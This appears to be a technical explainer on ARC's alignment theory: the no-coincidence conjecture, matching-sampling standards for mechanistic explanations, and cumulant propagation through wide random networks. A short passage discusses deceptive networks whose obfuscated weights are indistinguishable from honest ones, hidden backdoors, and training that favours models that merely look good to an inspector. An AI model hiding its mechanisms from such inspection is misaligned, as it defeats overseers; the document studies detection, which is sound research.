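A verifier that may make mistakes doesn't have to solve the puzzle. A random circuit almost never has the form "flip the last bits unless the first bits solve this puzzle", so the verifier can accept every circuit of that form and stay within its 1 percent limit. Neyman gives another example, a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other $2n$. Only $2^n$ inputs to the scrambled part matter, and each has a $2^{-n}$ chance of violating the property, so the circuit has the property with probability about $1/e$, or 37 percent. The verifier can't distinguish the circuits that have the property from those that don't, so it accepts them all.

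The conjecture therefore requires much less than a proof, since an explanation only has to show that a circuit is unusual in a way that could give it the property. This fits ARC's idea of a heuristic argument, but also means a verifier could satisfy the conjecture without determining much about any particular circuit. Neyman acknowledges that an explanation that $V$ accepts need not read naturally as a description of structure.

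### Evidence for and against the conjecture

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023. The forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* says that ARC's agenda depends at least partly on believing the conjecture, and that nobody at ARC had worked on it directly for some time. It was still open when John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson took it up in October 2025.

ARC has proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Take three groups of 10,000 points and connect each pair of points from different groups with probability 1/100. The resulting graph has about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. A graph with far more than ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC proved that, for large enough graphs, a short explanation can always reveal such an excess to a verifier that runs in linear time and so can't count the triangles. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended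 the result to other polygons and to permanents. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to test the principle and moved on to circuits.

ARC has also run experiments on small reversible circuits. When the researchers picked circuits at random from those with the property, they could immediately see why each one had it. This avoids the selection problem, because nobody chose the circuits for being easy to explain. But a small circuit has little room for structure that is hard to see, and the conjecture is about what happens as circuits grow.

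ARC's researchers say that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a reader's response to the post, tentatively takes the same view. It shows that if the conjecture and a further technical assumption are both true, the 1 percent allowance can shrink to any fixed positive fraction of the circuits without the property, although the verifier's running time may grow exponentially as the allowance shrinks. ARC's researchers found the stronger conclusion plausible but saw no particular reason to believe the technical assumption.

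The conjecture is unlikely to be refuted soon. If NP equaled coNP, an error-free verifier would exist and the conjecture would be true, so a refutation would also prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ. Both are among the hardest open problems in the field. Neyman doesn't expect a proof either. He thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. The lack of a refutation so far is therefore very weak evidence for the conjecture. Finding a specific verifier that seemed to work would be much stronger evidence.

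### Dunbar and Aaronson's version for neural networks

A similar conjecture about neural networks needs random networks that behave like random functions, so that a pattern in their outputs that looks surprising is actually unlikely to occur by chance. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, work out when random networks behave this way.

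They feed two inputs into a network with random weights and follow the correlation between the results from layer to layer. The answer depends on the network's non-linear function $\sigma$, known as its activation function. If the two inputs start with a correlation of 0, their correlation after the next layer is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. This stays at 0 only if $\sigma$ has an average of 0. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, has a positive average. The correlation rises to 0.32 after one such layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. A deep random ReLU network therefore treats very different inputs almost alike. The tanh function, an S-shaped curve centered on zero, has an average of 0, and with it the correlation between almost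 any two inputs shrinks exponentially with depth. A ReLU shifted down by $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ behaves in the same way.

The result relies on an approximation for very wide networks. At ordinary widths, some dependence between outputs remains, and it shrinks only polynomially with width. William Gay and colleagues proved in 2025 that the dependence is exponentially small for random reversible circuits.

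Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a conjecture for tanh networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, and take no position on whether it is true. The surprising property is that none of the $2^n$ inputs made up of 1s and −1s produces an output whose $n$ numbers are all negative. As stated, however, this property doesn't seem to be rare. Each input has a probability of about $2^{-n}$ of producing such an output, so if the outputs are nearly independent, a random network has the property with probability

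$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^n} \approx 0.37.$$

A verifier that accepted every network with the property would then have to accept about 37 percent of random networks, but the conjecture allows only 1 percent. Looking at only half of the output numbers easily fixes this. The probability then falls to about $e^{-2^{n/2}}$, which makes the property outrageously unlikely again. The theorem about activation functions doesn't depend on this detail.

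Even a repaired conjecture would be about randomly drawn networks and would not apply directly to trained ones. Dunbar and Aaronson see it as a first step. If it turned out to be false, they would take that as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect to find them inside AI models.

### Explanations that exist but cannot be found

The conjecture is that an explanation exists. It doesn't include a method for finding one, and cryptography suggests that doing so from a finished network could be impossible in practice.

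*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) defines indistinguishability obfuscation as a way of scrambling programs so that, if two circuits have the same input-output behavior, nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. With unlimited computing time, we could do this by replacing each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. All circuits of that size with the same behavior would then have identical code, and nothing would remain of how the original worked. Most cryptographers believe that an efficient method can achieve nearly the same effect.

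The objection is sometimes put more strongly, as the claim that scrambled code reveals nothing at all beyond inputs and outputs. That is a different guarantee, known as virtual black-box obfuscation, and cryptographers have proved that no method can provide it for every program. The weaker guarantee is enough to cause ARC trouble. If a deceptive network and an honest one behave identically on every input, their scrambled versions look the same, and no analysis of the weights could tell which mechanism was originally there. (Whether someone can hide a backdoor that does change the behavior on rare inputs is a separate question, which ARC has also studied.)

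Obfuscation doesn't refute the no-coincidence conjecture. A scrambled circuit still has an explanation, made up of the original circuit, an explanation for that circuit, and the random choices used to scramble it. Given these, a verifier could repeat the scrambling and check that the result matches. But someone who has only the scrambled circuit has no feasible way to recover them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that analyzing a model's weights could be hopeless in the worst case if someone had adversarially obfuscated them. It therefore plans to observe training, since someone who watched the scrambling from the start would already know the original program. Turning that record into an explanation is a separate problem. ARC considers monitoring training necessary for any probe meant to withstand an adversary.

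This reply assumes that the structure is visible when it first appears. Training would have to build a network's mechanisms in steps small enough to explain one at a time, each using the explanation so far. Watching a mechanism form would not help much if it was already hard to read when it first took shape. The method also requires the whole training history, so it can't help someone who has only the final weights. And it could fail if part of the structure came from somewhere else, for example if developers trained the network to imitate another model whose own training nobody had recorded.

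Ordinary training isn't designed to scramble anything, which is a reason to hope these conditions hold. But if training can favor models that merely look good to an inspector, as ARC fears, it could also favor mechanisms that are hard to recognize.

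## The standard of doing at least as well as sampling

Even if every surprising behavior has an explanation, ARC needs a way to tell when an explanation is good enough. For several years it looked for formal properties a good explanation should have. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton recalls that this work made some progress but that it was always confusing why any particular property was necessary.

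In 2025, ARC began to judge explanations by their usefulness instead. The test is whether an estimator given the explanation can be as accurate as sampling in the same computing time. This standard is demanding because sampling works on a function regardless of its structure.

### The matching sampling principle

Let $M_\theta$ be a network, or any other program, with weights $\theta$. It takes a random string of bits $x$ and returns a number. If we run it on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs and average the results, the expected squared error is

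$$\varepsilon^2\, \text{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)],$$

where the variance measures how much the output differs from one input to another. Choosing $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, means 10,000 runs. If the output is 0 for half of the inputs and 1 for the other half, the average of those runs is typically off by 0.005.

ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle required an estimator that, given a suitable explanation $\pi$, has no more error than sampling and takes no more time. But ARC noticed that if the true average is 0.42, the explanation could just be the number 0.42, which the estimator could copy. This explanation would be short and perfectly accurate, but it would not show how the network works.

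To close the loophole, ARC split the input into a context $c$ and the remaining bits $x$. The explanation has to be fixed before anyone draws $c$ at random, and the estimator must then find the average over $x$ for that particular $c$. If $c$ has 100 bits, it has about $10^{30}$ possible values, far too many for an explanation to list the answer for each one.

The final version is as follows. For every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $G$, and for every setting of the weights $\theta$ there is an explanation $\pi$ of length at most $O(|\theta|)$, such that for every $\varepsilon > 0$:

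1. $G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon)$ runs in time $O\big(\text{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2\big)$.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, satisfies
$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$
3. $G$ is mechanistic.

The limit on length restricts the explanation $\pi$ to at most a constant multiple of the network's size. ARC wants this partly because it hopes to build up $\pi$ during training, using about as much compute as adjusting the weights takes. It also thinks that no object needs a longer explanation, because it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more structure than its size could hold.

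Condition 1 gives the estimator about as much time as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network take. The $O$ again hides a constant, so an estimator that was always a hundred times slower than sampling would still meet the condition.

Condition 2 requires the estimator to be as accurate as sampling on average over contexts, but the estimator may do badly on some. ARC could not require accuracy in every context, because the architecture might treat $c$ as a computer program and run it on $x$. The estimator would then have to predict any program's behavior without an explanation of it.

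The principle covers every architecture, including one that treats its weights as a program and runs that program for up to a million steps. An estimator that worked for this architecture would work for all the others, because any network can be written as such a program.

It also covers more sophisticated kinds of sampling. Importance sampling, for example, draws the inputs that matter most more often and then corrects for having done so. We can treat the whole importance-sampling procedure as the program $M$, with its random choices as the input. The principle then requires a mechanistic estimate that is at least as accurate as one run of the procedure and takes about as long. (The argument has a small gap, because it needs a single estimator that works however many samples the procedure draws.)

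### A circuit that depends on ten bits

Suppose a boolean circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on about 49 percent of its inputs, while a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 50 percent. With $2^{100}$ inputs, chance can't account for a gap of one percentage point. Sampling would reveal the gap after about 10,000 runs. ARC's intuition is that the gap must come from some structure in the circuit, and that an estimator could use this structure if it were given an explanation of it.

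The gap might arise because different gates share an input, as in the small circuit whose true probability was 0.25 instead of the estimated 0.47. An explanation could include the shared input, which would let the estimator correct its estimate without running the circuit.

Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output. Then only 1,024 cases matter, and the circuit might output 1 on 502 of them. A count like that is well within chance for 1,024 coin flips, so it needs no explanation itself. The explanation only has to identify the ten bits, and the estimator can then run the circuit once for each case to get the exact answer. Without the explanation, its estimate would have to stay near 50 percent, and sampling would become more accurate after about 2,500 runs.

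If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator checks 512 of the cases and counts each of the others as one half. Its expected squared error is

$$\frac{512 \times 1/4}{1024^2} \approx 0.00012,$$

compared with $\frac{1/4}{512} \approx 0.00049$ for sampling. For circuits whose 1,024 cases look like coin flips, the typical errors in percentage points are:

| Runs of the circuit | Sampling | Mechanistic estimate |
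|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 1.6 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |

The mechanistic estimate does far better than sampling with very few runs, because it starts from a good guess, and with 1,024 runs, because it has covered every case. The two methods are closest at 512 runs, where their typical errors differ by a factor of two. ARC asks its estimators only to match sampling because, for some functions and budgets, even a full account of the structure gives only a small advantage.

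Matching sampling would not alone make AI safer, because developers can already sample. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion and we can run the model only a million times. An estimator that always returned 0 would satisfy the accuracy condition for a million runs, but it would be useless as a warning. ARC hopes that a mechanistic method able to match sampling in every case will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the principle.

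### Finding the explanation during training

Like the no-coincidence conjecture, the principle says that an explanation exists but not how to find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". Let $T$ be a training algorithm that turns a random seed $s$ into weights $\theta = T(s)$. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training data. For every such $T$, there must be an explaining algorithm $E$ that takes the same seed and produces an explanation $\pi = E(s)$, with

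$$\text{Time}(E) \leq O(\text{Time}(T)).$$

The estimator has to meet the same three conditions as before, except that the error and variance are now averages over both contexts and seeds:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\Big[\big(G(T(s), E(s), c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_{c,s}\big[\text{Var}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big].$$

This is ARC's plan to monitor training, with a limit on the cost. If $E$ took as long as training, it would double the cost of producing a model, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. The original version is the special case in which $T$ and $E$ both have unlimited computing time, so $T$ can pick the hardest possible weights and $E$ can pick the most helpful explanation.

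Unlike the verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture, the estimator doesn't have to check that an explanation is true. Suppose that $T$ tries a huge number of random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average is high because of luck and selection, and there may be no short proof of it from the weights. But $E$ has access to the search, so it can record that the weights were an unusually lucky draw, and $G$ must take this as given.

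ARC has considered requiring explanations that $G$ can verify, but it would then allow $G$ up to $|\theta|$ times as long to run, which is up to a billion times as long for a network with a billion weights. ARC prefers to rely on $E$, since a solution would already come with a guarantee of accuracy. That guarantee holds only on average over seeds, but a developer who trains one very large model needs the explanation to be right for that model.

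### What counts as mechanistic

Without condition 3, the principle would be trivially true, because ordinary sampling already meets the other two conditions.

ARC's rule against generalizing from observed to unseen behavior excludes some methods that don't look like sampling at first. Suppose an algorithm uses the weights to calculate a description of the activations at a network's fourth layer, without running any inputs. It then draws 100 samples from this description and finds that a neuron in layer 6 and another in layer 8 tend to be active together. Under ARC's rule, the algorithm cannot infer from these samples that the two are correlated in general, even though every step before the sampling was mechanistic. The same applies to sampling any more complicated object derived from the network. An algorithm may still choose at random what to examine, as it could with the prime factors.

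According to Hilton, an algorithm is mechanistic only if it identifies the reason for a result before generalizing from it. In *Low probability estimation* he says that people at ARC can now confidently classify most algorithms as mechanistic or not, but can't yet state the definition in a form that anyone else could check.

Replacing "mechanistic" with "deterministic", which has a precise meaning, would forbid the harmless use of randomness in choosing what to check and would still allow a form of sampling. A random list of inputs meets the accuracy condition on average, so for any given network and $\varepsilon$ at least one fixed list must meet it too. If that list fits into $\pi$, a deterministic algorithm can run the network on those inputs and average the results.

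*Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of informal notes on ARC's thinking, applies the deterministic reading to logical formulas. The notes conclude that proving the resulting conjecture would settle a question that current complexity theory cannot. Their author warns that they contain major errors, so this is at best a hint of how hard a precise version might be to prove. The notes also report that a colleague was fairly sure a related version, which keeps the word "mechanistic", was false, but add that it might still be true in spirit.

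That reaction shows why the general principle can't be refuted as it stands. To refute it, someone would have to prove that, for some architecture, no algorithm that is fast and accurate enough is mechanistic, and nobody can prove that without a definition of "mechanistic". Failed attempts don't refute the principle either, because if an estimator does worse than sampling, ARC can conclude that the explanation left out some of the structure. Individual cases are easier to assess, because anyone can check an algorithm's speed and accuracy, and it is usually clear from how the algorithm works whether it is mechanistic.

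### The first solved cases

ARC started with problems that have no trained weights and therefore need no explanation. In one, we draw $k$ random vectors $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ in $n$ dimensions and ask how likely it is that another random vector $x$ has a non-negative dot product with all of them. Each $v_t$ defines a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, so this probability is the share of the space that lies in all $k$ half-spaces. It is also the probability that every output of a one-layer ReLU network is switched on.

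A random $x$ lies in any one half-space with probability 1/2, so the presumption of independence gives $2^{-k}$ as the probability that it lies in all $k$. To improve on this estimate, ARC's method goes through the half-spaces one at a time and keeps a polynomial in $x$ that approximates whether $x$ lies in all of them so far. It starts with the constant 1. At each step it multiplies the polynomial by a function equal to 1 if $x$ lies in the next half-space and 0 otherwise, and replaces the product with the closest low-degree polynomial. After the last step, it calculates the polynomial's exact average.

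With two vectors of length 1 and polynomials of degree 1, we can do this by hand. If $x$ is Gaussian, the best approximation to the first test is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, v_1 \cdot x$$

(here $\pi$ is the number 3.14…, not an explanation). Multiplying this by the second test and averaging gives

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{2\pi}.$$

The first term is the estimate assuming independence, and the second corrects for how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. If they are 60 degrees apart, so that $v_1 \cdot v_2 = 1/2$, the estimate is 0.330, and the true probability is 1/3.

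Higher degrees are more accurate but take more computation. To compete with sampling, ARC uses the largest degree $d$ for which $n^d \leq 1/\varepsilon^2$. In 100 dimensions, a limit of 10,000 samples allows degree 2, and the polynomial has 5,151 coefficients. Finding the best approximation by ordinary regression would take about $1/\varepsilon^4$ operations for each vector (100 million in this example), while sampling needs only about $n/\varepsilon^2$ (one million). ARC reduced the number of operations by building the polynomials from Hermite polynomials, a standard family suited to Gaussian variables.

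ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, published in May 2026, extends this approach to other problems of the form

$$M(c, x) = F(c_1, x) \cdot F(c_2, x) \cdots F(c_k, x).$$

| Problem | Each $c_i$ | $x$ | Factor $F(c_i, x)$ | Compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces | A random vector | A random vector | 1 if $c_i \cdot x \geq 0$, otherwise 0 | Roughly as good or better, up to logarithmic factors |
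| Logical formulas (3-SAT) | A random clause such as "$x_1$ or not $x_4$ or $x_7$" | A random assignment of true and false | 1 if $x$ satisfies the clause, otherwise 0 | Roughly as good or better, up to logarithmic factors |
| Permanents | A random matrix row of 0s and 1s | A random ordering of the columns | The entry that $x$ picks from the row | Further behind |

The general method is called deduction–projection. A deduction step multiplies in the next factor, and a projection step simplifies the result to keep it manageable in size. The projection only has to preserve what is likely to affect the final average, given the factors still to come. Because the distribution of those factors is known, the algorithm can calculate which components matter most and drop the rest. The method works well only when the problem has enough symmetry to make this calculation fast.

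These results are real but modest. ARC released the details as internal notes, not a finished paper. In the half-space experiment that Hilton presented, the mechanistic method's error fell slightly faster than sampling's as the budget grew. But he counted one polynomial term as one sample, although a term takes more computation, so the experiment doesn't show at what budget the mechanistic method would start to beat sampling. In 2025 ARC also listed permanents of random matrices with entries of 1 and −1 among its solved problems, but it now describes that case as trivial. The terms of such a permanent are uncorrelated and average to zero, so an estimate of 0 beats sampling until the number of samples approaches $n!$, the number of terms.

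Above all, the solved problems test only the estimator. They involve no learned structure, so solving them can't show whether a suitable explanation exists or whether an algorithm could find it. ARC calls random networks the base case that any study of trained networks must build on. One of its newer methods, which also applies to 3-SAT, goes slightly beyond pure randomness by letting an adversary choose the sizes of certain coefficients, as long as their signs are random. But in 2025 ARC had no solution for half-spaces produced by a learning algorithm.

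ARC has made more progress with this method on networks with several layers. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* applies deduction and projection layer by layer to estimate the average output of a wide random network without running it.

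## Estimating random networks by propagating cumulants

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP is a simple kind of layered network.

The network has $L$ hidden layers, and every layer has the same number of neurons, $n$, known as the width. It computes

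$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)} \phi\big(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi(W^{(1)} x) \cdots\big),$$

where each $W$ is an $n \times n$ matrix of weights and $\phi$ is the activation function, usually ReLU. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, a common starting point for training. The inputs are $n$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. An estimator receives the weights and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and has to estimate the average of each output over all inputs, with a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$.

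The weights stay fixed while the inputs vary. If we averaged over the weights too, the answer would always be 0, because the last layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive. Most earlier theory of wide random networks averages over the weights for a fixed input, but here the answer has to be right for one particular network.

### Passing cumulants through the layers

Instead of running the network on any input, the algorithm keeps a summary of how the activations at one layer vary, and uses it to calculate a summary for the next. The summary consists of cumulants. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second cumulant of two variables is their covariance, which is the part of their average product that the means don't account for:

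$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \kappa(X)\,\kappa(Y) + \kappa(X, Y).$$

Higher cumulants follow the same pattern. For a variable $D$ with mean 0, the fourth cumulant is $\mathbb{E}[D^4] - 3\,\mathbb{E}[D^2]^2$. The third and higher cumulants of a Gaussian distribution are all zero, so these cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

The algorithm, cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants up to some maximum order $K$:

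1. Start with the inputs. Their means are 0, their variances are 1, and all their other cumulants are 0.
2. Calculate the cumulants after multiplication by the weight matrix.
3. Estimate the cumulants after the activation function, and drop those above order $K$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer, multiply by the last matrix, and return the means.

Step 2 introduces no new error. If $z = Wh$, then

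$$\kappa(z_i, z_j) = \sum_{a,b} W_{ia} W_{jb}\, \kappa(h_a, h_b),$$

and a third-order cumulant needs three copies of $W$ instead of two. The approximation comes in step 3.

We can expect low orders to be enough because each $z_i$ is a sum of $n$ small terms with random coefficients. By the central limit theorem, such a sum should be close to Gaussian, whatever the distribution of the individual terms. For polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that a cumulant of $r$ different neurons typically has a squared size of at most about $n^{1-r}$. Covariances between different neurons are therefore around $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.06 at width 256, and third-order cumulants are around $1/n$. The lowest order the algorithm drops is $K+1$, so we can hope for a squared error of about $n^{-K}$.

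### A worked example with two neurons

To pass cumulants through $\phi$, the algorithm writes it as a sum of Hermite polynomials. Suppose $z$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\phi(z) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\, \hat\phi_k\, \sigma^k\, \text{He}_k\!\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\text{He}_0(t) = 1$, $\text{He}_1(t) = t$, $\text{He}_2(t) = t^2 - 1$, and so on. The Hermite coefficient $\hat\phi_0$ is the average value of $\phi(z)$, and $\hat\phi_1$ is its average slope. For ReLU and a standard Gaussian, the expansion starts

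$$\text{ReLU}(z) \approx 0.399 + 0.5\,z + 0.199\,(z^2 - 1).$$

At $z = 1$ these three terms give 0.90 instead of 1, and at $z = -1$ they give −0.10 instead of 0. Cutting off the expansion at a given degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest average squared error over the Gaussian.

If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are jointly Gaussian, the covariance after the activation function is

$$\text{Cov}[\phi(z_1), \phi(z_2)] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\, \hat\phi_k^{(1)}\, \hat\phi_k^{(2)}\, \text{Cov}[z_1, z_2]^k,$$

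with a separate set of coefficients for each neuron. Wu and colleagues credit this formula to Wright and colleagues (2024), and trace the broader idea of pushing means and variances through a network back at least to Frey and Hinton (1999).

Now take a network with two standard Gaussian inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and first-layer weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Then

$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = 0.6\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2.$$

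Both have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be their values after ReLU, and suppose the next neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$. We want that neuron's average output.

Each $h$ has mean 0.399 and variance $0.5 - 0.399^2 \approx 0.341$, so $h_1 - h_2$ has mean 0. The average of ReLU over a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ is $0.399\,\sigma$, so if we treat $h_1 - h_2$ as Gaussian, we need only its variance.

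Under the presumption of independence, the variance is $0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682$. The standard deviation is 0.826 and the estimate is 0.329.

But $h_1$ and $h_2$ both depend on $x_1$. The formula gives their covariance as

$$0.5^2 \times 0.6 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.399^2 \times 0.6^2 + \ldots \approx 0.150 + 0.029 + 0.001 = 0.180.$$

The variance of the difference falls to $0.682 - 2 \times 0.180 \approx 0.322$, and the estimate falls to 0.227.

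The exact mean is 0.178. The variance is now correct, so the remaining error comes entirely from the shape of the distribution. On about 35 percent of inputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both negative, so the distribution of $h_1 - h_2$ has a spike at exactly 0 that a Gaussian lacks. The third cumulant of the difference is zero by symmetry, but the fourth is about 0.22, and correcting for it lowers the estimate to 0.206.

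| What the estimate takes into account | Estimated mean |
|---|---|
| Means and variances, assuming independence | 0.329 |
| Covariance as well | 0.227 |
| Fourth cumulant of $h_1 - h_2$ as well | 0.206 |
| Exact value | 0.178 |

The published algorithm for $K = 2$ is slightly cruder than this calculation because it keeps only the first term of the covariance formula, which would give a covariance of 0.150 and an estimate of 0.246. The omission hardly matters in a wide random network, where covariances are smaller. With a covariance of 0.06 instead of 0.6, the second term is only about 2 percent of the first.

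For higher orders, a more general formula sums over all the ways cumulants can link a group of neurons. For example, the third-order cumulant of $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ includes a term in which one covariance links $h_1$ to $h_2$ and another links $h_2$ to $h_3$. Third-order cumulants therefore appear after the first ReLU, although the Gaussian inputs had none.

### Why repeated neurons cause trouble

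A neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so the same formula should give the variance of $h_1$. With $\text{Cov}[z_1, z_1] = 1$, the terms are

$$0.250 + 0.080 + 0.007 + \ldots = 0.341.$$

Keeping only the first term gives 0.25, which is more than 25% too low. For two different neurons, the omitted terms shrink as the network gets wider, because they contain higher powers of a small covariance. A neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink, so the error doesn't shrink either. The same problem affects any higher cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once, such as $\kappa(h_1, h_1, h_2)$.

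Wu and colleagues repair this with what they call power cumulants. For the variance, the algorithm calculates the average of $h_1^2$ directly and subtracts the square of the mean. Both averages involve only one Gaussian variable, so for ReLU there are exact formulas. In general, the algorithm takes Hermite expansions of the powers of $\phi$ as well as of $\phi$ itself, and then rewrites each cumulant with a repeated neuron in terms of cumulants without one. For example,

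$$\kappa(h_1, h_1, h_2) = \kappa(h_1^2, h_2) - 2\,\kappa(h_1)\,\kappa(h_1, h_2).$$

The large terms that the naive version cut off are now inside the coefficients for $\phi^2$.

Odd values of $K$ need another correction. When every neuron in an order-$r$ cumulant appears an even number of times, as in $\kappa(z_1, z_1, z_2, z_2)$, the cumulant's squared size can be as large as $n^{2-r}$ instead of $n^{1-r}$. At order 4 that is $n^{-2}$, which is too large to ignore if $K = 3$ is to achieve an error of $n^{-3}$. The algorithm only needs to track the sum of these cumulants, a single number called the full trace.

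This is easiest to see for $K = 1$, where the full trace is the sum of all the variances in a layer. The algorithm divides it by $n$ to get the average variance, and then estimates the variance of each neuron in the next layer as

$$\sigma_i^2 = \sigma_{\text{mean}}^2 \sum_j W_{ij}^2.$$

Replacing the individual variances with their average works because each neuron takes a randomly weighted sum of the whole previous layer, so the differences between the variances largely cancel.

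To check that both repairs were necessary, the researchers removed them and tested the algorithm on networks with four hidden layers. The squared error stopped falling as the width grew, and at width 256 the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling. ARC had introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, and it says it discovered the details that make the method accurate only because it had started trying to outperform sampling. This is fairly good evidence that the new standard was useful. Comparison with sampling exposes errors that might look tolerable in isolation, such as a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, because an error that never shrinks will eventually make the method worse than sampling.

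### Cost and the two theorems

The matrix multiplications take most of the computation. A layer of width $n$ has about $n^K$ cumulants of order $K$, and multiplying them by the weights takes about $n^{K+1}$ operations. At width 256, the table of third-order cumulants has almost 17 million entries.

The factorized version of the algorithm avoids writing out this table. For $K = 3$, it stores three matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ such that the cumulant for neurons $a$, $b$ and $c$ is

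$$\sum_j A_{aj} B_{bj} C_{cj},$$

averaged over the six ways of ordering $a$, $b$ and $c$. Multiplying the whole table by $W$ then only requires multiplying each of the three matrices by $W$. The final estimate is the same, but the number of operations falls by a factor of about $n$.

Factorization helps less in deeper networks, because every layer adds another $6n$ columns to each matrix. The total number of operations is proportional to $n^3 L^2$, compared with $n^4 L$ for the basic version. With four hidden layers of width 256, the factorized version needs about a fifth as many operations, counting only the leading terms. In a deep enough network, it needs more operations than the basic version.

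Sampling needs about $n^K$ runs to reach a squared error of $n^{-K}$, and each run takes about $n^2$ operations. For a fixed number of layers, and ignoring constant factors, the comparison is:

| $K$ | Squared error | Basic algorithm | Factorized algorithm | Sampling to the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/n$ | $n^2$ | Same as basic | $n^3$ |
| 2 | $1/n^2$ | $n^3$ | Same as basic | $n^4$ |
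| 3 | $1/n^3$ | $n^4$ | $n^3$ | $n^5$ |
| 4 | $1/n^4$ | $n^5$ | $n^4$ | $n^6$ |

These figures are for tolerances that match a whole value of $K$. If the tolerance falls between two rows, the algorithm has to use the larger $K$ and do more work than the tolerance requires, while sampling can use only as many samples as it needs. In the worst case this increases the algorithm's work by a factor of $n$, so the guarantees are weaker than they appear in the table.

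The paper states them as two theorems. Theorem 5.1 assumes a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions and random Gaussian weights. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ may shrink as the width grows, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. Under these conditions there is an estimator whose squared error, averaged over the random weights, is $O(\varepsilon^2)$ as $n$ grows, and which runs in time

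$$O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

This matches sampling. Theorem 5.2 adds the condition that $\varepsilon^2$ is at most about $1/n^2$, and the time falls to

$$O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

which beats sampling by a factor of the width. The proof goes through the network layer by layer and shows that the error in each cumulant stays small enough after every step.

ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorems do not cover the networks in the main experiments. Only polynomials have finite Hermite expansions. For other functions, Wu and colleagues do not expect the resulting formula for the cumulants to converge at any fixed width. They would have to prove instead that the formula, cut off after a fixed number of terms, becomes more accurate as the network gets wider. They believe this is possible with more work, and the experiments on ReLU suggest the same.

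A more important limit is that the theorems let the width grow while $\varepsilon$ shrinks, whereas the matching sampling principle requires an estimator to do as well as sampling at every $\varepsilon$ for a given architecture. If the width is fixed and the computing budget keeps increasing, sampling becomes as accurate as we like, but tracking more cumulants may not help. Whether any mechanistic method can do as well as sampling in that case is an open problem, even for random weights.

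### Results on networks of realistic width

The researchers tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, with $K$ from 1 to 4. They repeated each test with five random sets of weights. To find the true averages, they ran each network on $2^{34}$ random inputs (about 17 billion), which took far more computation than any of the algorithms. They divided the squared error by the variance of the network's output, so that sampling with $N$ inputs has an error of exactly $1/N$.

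At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. The size of the advantage depended heavily on depth:

| Hidden layers (width 256) | Factorized versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of around 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of around 10 to 100 |
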